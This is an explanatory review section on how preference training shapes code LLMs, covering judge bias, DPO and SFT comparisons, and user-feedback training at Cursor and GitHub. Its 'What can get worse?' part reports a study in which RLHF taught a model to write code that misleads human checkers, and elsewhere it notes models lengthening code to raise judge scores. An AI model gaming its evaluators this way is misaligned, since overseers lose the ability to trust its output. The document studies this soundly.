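A judge's consistent bias doesn't average out over thousands of preference pairs. Suppose a judge compares many pairs of equally good programs and chooses the more heavily commented one 65% of the time. Comments are then the only feature that predicts the label. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on these pairs would learn to give heavy commenting a bonus of

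```
ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62
```

Training the code LLM can turn this small bonus into a strong habit. In both RLHF and DPO, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β). With β = 0.1, the odds of writing the heavily commented version instead of the sparse one change by a factor of

```
exp(0.62 / 0.1) ≈ 490
```

If the model originally wrote the heavily commented version 20% of the time, the odds were 1 to 4. After training, they would be about 490 to 4, so it would write heavy comments more than 99% of the time. A judge's mild preference can therefore become something the model does almost every time, although real training usually stops well short of this ideal policy and other preferences in the data may favor fewer comments.

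If the developer then evaluates the new model with the same judge, the extra comments will look like an improvement. Only a different judge or human evaluators could reveal that users don't want them.

There is indirect evidence that this happens. Kadam cites a study of general RLHF in which longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward, which the researchers traced to the reward models, but notes that the study didn't examine code quality. The direction of the bias also depends on the judge. Mittal and colleagues describe a code edit where the developer wanted more comments but the judge preferred fewer. Labels like that one would teach a model to comment too little.

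A developer can check for this bias before training by measuring how often the chosen response is the longer or more heavily commented one. If the share is far from half, the developer can then have people judge some pairs that differ only in their comments. Stripping comments from every pair would remove the bias, but would also make it impossible to learn from the data how much commentary users want.

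## Does training on preference data produce code that people prefer?

The most direct test would be to have programmers compare a model's code from before and after preference training, without telling them which is which. Researchers more often rely on LLM judges or unit tests, as Weyssow and colleagues did in 2024 when they trained a model on CodeUltraFeedback.

### Training a model on CodeUltraFeedback

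Weyssow and colleagues chose CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, which was small enough to train on one 24-gigabyte graphics card and had scored poorly in the dataset's ratings. They trained one version with SFT, one with DPO, and one with SFT followed by DPO. For SFT they used about 100,000 other instructions from the same source collection, with answers by GPT-4. They used the 9,500 preference pairs only for DPO, so the results for the SFT-only version don't test the preference data.

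They tested the models on CodeUltraFeedback-Bench, the 500 instructions they had set aside, with 100 for each of the five preferences. An LLM judge reads each answer alongside a reference answer, gives its reasons and rates the answer from 1 to 10. With GPT-4-Turbo's answers as references, the average ratings were:

| Model | Rated by GPT-3.5-Turbo | Rated by GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, untuned | 5.46 | 4.72 |
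| With SFT | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| With DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| With SFT, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |
| WizardCoder-33B | 6.26 | 6.75 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.18 | 7.35 |

Both judges gave the trained models higher ratings, but their ratings differed on which kind of training helped more. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings rose by 1.33 points with DPO alone and 0.37 with SFT alone. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings rose by 0.36 points with DPO alone and 1.12 with SFT alone, and applying DPO after SFT added only 0.01. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the fully trained model above WizardCoder-33B and almost as high as itself, while GPT-4-Turbo rated it well below both WizardCoder-33B and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

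GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the DPO pairs, so the larger gain in its ratings shows that the model learned this judge's preferences, but not that anyone else would like the code more. GPT-4-Turbo isn't a neutral judge either, because GPT-4 wrote the answers used for SFT. Each judge's ratings rose most after training on data that came from it or a closely related model. A judge from another company would have been a better check.

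There is some reason to trust GPT-3.5-Turbo more, because GPT-4 agreed much less than GPT-3.5 did with the two researchers' own readability ratings (kappa of 0.48 and 0.43). But the researchers rated only the fully trained model's answers, so the experiment provides no human evidence that training improved the code.

Weyssow and colleagues ran DPO for five passes through the data, and by the end the model ranked all the training pairs as labelled. Some of those labels are probably wrong, so the model must have memorised some of the judge's mistakes too.

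### Why did the trained model pass more tests?

The fully trained model also solved more of HumanEval+. Its pass@1 rose by 10.5% relative to the untuned model, and its pass@10 by 26.6%. The separate results show that the preference pairs deserve little of the credit:

| Version of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 33.2% | 54.9% |
| With SFT | 45.6% | 79.3% |
| With DPO | 35.8% | 70.1% |
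| With SFT, then DPO | 36.7% | 69.5% |

SFT alone did best by a wide margin, probably because it trained the model to imitate GPT-4's programs. Adding DPO removed most of SFT's gain in pass@1 (8.9 of 12.4 points), though Weyssow and colleagues call the reduction slight.

DPO may have helped the untuned model because highly rated answers tend to come from stronger models, whose code is more often correct. The same pairs could do harm after SFT because most of the chosen answers came from models weaker than GPT-4, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings barely distinguished working programs from broken ones.

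The larger gain in pass@10 suggests that training made many problems solvable occasionally rather than a few solvable every time. Raising a model's chance of solving a problem from 0 to 10% per attempt adds 10 points to that problem's pass@1 but about 65 to its pass@10.

### When does DPO add something to SFT?

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, from July 2025, proposes a rule for choosing between SFT and DPO. Suppose a model can write three programs, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and a preference pair favours the first over the second. Perfect SFT on the first program would raise its probability to 1. DPO's loss can reach zero when the second program's probability falls to zero, even if the first's drops to 0.2 and the third's rises to 0.8.

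If the first program already passes every test, moving probability to the third can't improve correctness and may reduce it. If the first is only the fastest program found so far, the third might be faster. The paper therefore predicts that SFT is enough when a tool can confirm that a program is as good as possible, and that DPO should follow SFT when a better program may still exist. The argument for adding DPO is weaker, because the pair contains no information about the third program. In the paper's experiments, probability moved towards whatever was already most likely under the model, which could be better or worse.

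The researchers tested the rule on six tasks, using contest problems from the APPS collection. They placed correctness, security and code smells (patterns that a linter flags as signs of poor design) in the first group, and speed, complexity and conciseness in the second. For each task they built between 3,145 and 9,077 preference pairs and trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The security scores below are the share of answers that a security benchmark rated secure. The others are the share of 500 problems for which at least one of five programs passed the tests and met the criterion. The first four columns of scores are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

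| Task | Untuned | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | Models for which adding DPO beat SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Security | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% | 3 of 6 |
| Code smells | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% | 0 of 6 |
| Speed | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Complexity | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% | 1 of 6 |
| Conciseness | 11.4% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 18.2% | 4 of 6 |

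The results support using SFT alone for correctness and code smells. The evidence for adding DPO is weaker. Adding DPO improved speed for four of the six models, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two problems out of 500, while Magicoder lost 2.6 points. On average, SFT alone did slightly better on speed, at 12.8% against 12.5%. Adding DPO helped conciseness more clearly. For all six models, it raised the share of test-passing programs that were more concise than the reference solution.

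The paper also introduces adaptive preference optimization (APO), which combines the two losses in one training run:

```
APO loss = α · DPO loss + (1 − α) · SFT loss
```

Here α is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of the chosen response. Training is meant to start close to SFT and move towards DPO as the model learns. But code is predictable enough that α may be large from the start. For example, a 100-token response with a log-probability of −40 gives α = exp(−40/100), or about 0.67.

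APO beat SFT followed by DPO in 14 of 18 comparisons on speed, complexity and conciseness, and took 219 minutes rather than 344 in the correctness runs. SFT alone took 122 minutes, and APO never beat it on correctness or code smells. APO's speed scores also need checking, because one of them is 21.9%, which isn't possible with 500 problems worth 0.2 percentage points each.

Tests and software tools supplied all the labels and scores, and no people rated the code, despite the paper's title. The paper assumes that people prefer shorter programs, but by that measure the dense comprehension in the duplicate-removal example would rank above the plain loop that a beginner could follow.

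### Training on rubrics and user feedback

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon*, from June 2026, comes closer to a test with people. The team built an LLM judge that scores web pages against a checklist. One model plans a series of actions, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, and a browser carries them out. The judge then examines images from a recording of the session along with the code.

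A partly trained version of Qwen3.7-Plus wrote four answers to each request. The judge selected the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers. Its score on an internal benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84, which is good evidence that the training led to web pages people like better. But the baseline was the model before this fine-tuning, so some of the gain may have come from more training on web pages rather than from the judge's choices. The benchmark also covers only web development, where people can see the result without reading the code.

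When the reward in reinforcement learning came from judges that only read the code or looked at still images, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. This didn't happen with the judge that used the page.

A judge that ranks models well could still label preference pairs badly. In an earlier comparison from the same work, a checklist judge given only code and still images ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human raters did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but its choices matched people's in only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain part of the gap.

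The team separately trained a model on feedback from the company's senior engineers. An LLM classified each reply in 535,737 rounds of conversation with a coding assistant as approval, rejection or neither. After the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied users usually just move on to the next task.

The researchers then applied a version of KTO to the approved and rejected work. Compared with SFT on the same conversations, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. An LLM judge also rated the KTO model's communication on failed tasks as better than the SFT model's. Although the feedback came from real users, the paper includes no test of whether engineers preferred the new model.

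Giving rejected answers no weight in SFT lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving them 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%, possibly because most of the code in a rejected answer is still sound.

Themis hasn't been tested this way. Paul and colleagues evaluated it as a judge of code, and their paper doesn't list training a code LLM with it as a contribution.

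### What happens when users try the trained models?

Companies that make programming tools can test a model on live users by giving some of them the old version and some the new. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training the model behind the Cursor editor's suggestions on what users accept and reject. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, its expected reward is

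```
0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

The model learns to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher.

GitHub reports similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict a programmer's next change. It trained the model with SFT and later with reinforcement learning, in which a large reasoning model graded the suggestions. Multiplying the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate gives the change in the number accepted:

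| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, or slightly fewer, but they saw fewer unwanted ones. This helps people concentrate, but it doesn't mean the code itself got better. GitHub also changed the prompts and made responses faster, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone.

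Project history can be poor training data. GitHub first trained a model on internal pull requests, and the model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an untuned one. Pull requests show the finished change but not the steps a programmer took to reach it. GitHub got better results after recording volunteers as they edited code.

How often users keep generated code is a better measure of their preference than how often they accept it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that training Cursor's coding agent on users' responses increased the rate at which its edits stayed in the project by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The gains are small, and the report gives no margin of error. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, which could have pleased users by itself.

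GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a larger gain for a different Copilot model, whose users accepted and kept 20% more characters. That model had several new stages of training and was also faster. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina et al., 2025) describes using DPO to suppress unhelpful completions in JetBrains' editors, but its usage data come from a "similar" deployment, not from the released models.

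### What can get worse?

**Correctness.** Training for human approval can make mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) imitated hurried human checking by rewarding a model based on only the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

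After training, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The programs also became less readable. The reward didn't come from a preference dataset, and the students judged correctness rather than style. Still, the experiment shows that human evaluation needs an independent check of correctness, because otherwise bugs that are harder to find could be mistaken for progress.

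The complexity task in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* shows a milder conflict. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, adding DPO after SFT raised the share of programs simpler than the reference, among those that passed the tests, from 96.2% to 97.6%. But the share of problems with a program that was both simple and correct fell from 22.8% to 20.4%. The paper suggests that DPO reduced the number of programs that passed.

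CodeUltraFeedback's readability rubric rewards thorough comments, while the conciseness task rewards the shortest program. A model trained on both would get conflicting feedback unless the instructions specified which the user wanted. GitHub had both problems with Copilot's completions. Optimising for acceptance rate favoured short, simple suggestions, while an early version of its reinforcement learning produced too many comments. GitHub then added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

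**Speed.** Readable code can be slower, as in this version of the duplicate-removing function:

```python
def remove_duplicates(items):
    unique = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in unique:
            unique.append(x)
    items[:] = unique
```

A beginner can follow this, but `x not in unique` may search the whole list for every item. For a list without duplicates, doubling the length makes the function do about four times as much work. A set would avoid the repeated searching, but the reader would have one more thing to understand.

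None of these training experiments measures how often a model makes this trade. CodeUltraFeedback-Bench rates each answer on a single preference, so it can't show whether more readable answers were slower. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* trains a separate model for each task and scores it on that task alone. Scoring every trained model on all the criteria would reveal such conflicts without new training.

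Training a single model also means choosing one behaviour for users who want different things. Some developers told GitHub that its edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted more of them, and GitHub concluded that "there's no universal preference".

Cursor's reward illustrates how averaging can fail users who want different things. Suppose half the users want to see any suggestion with at least a 10% chance of being right, and the other half want at least 50%. Averaging their rewards gives a threshold of 30%, which produces the highest average reward possible with a single threshold. But the first group misses suggestions it would have liked to see, such as those with a 20% chance of being right, and the second group has to dismiss suggestions with a 40% chance.

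GitHub lets developers adjust how its suggestions behave and is exploring a model that adapts to each person's editing. Cursor is considering versions of its model for particular organisations or kinds of work. Testing these would require comparing the adapted and standard models for the same users, because an average over everyone could hide worse results for some of them.
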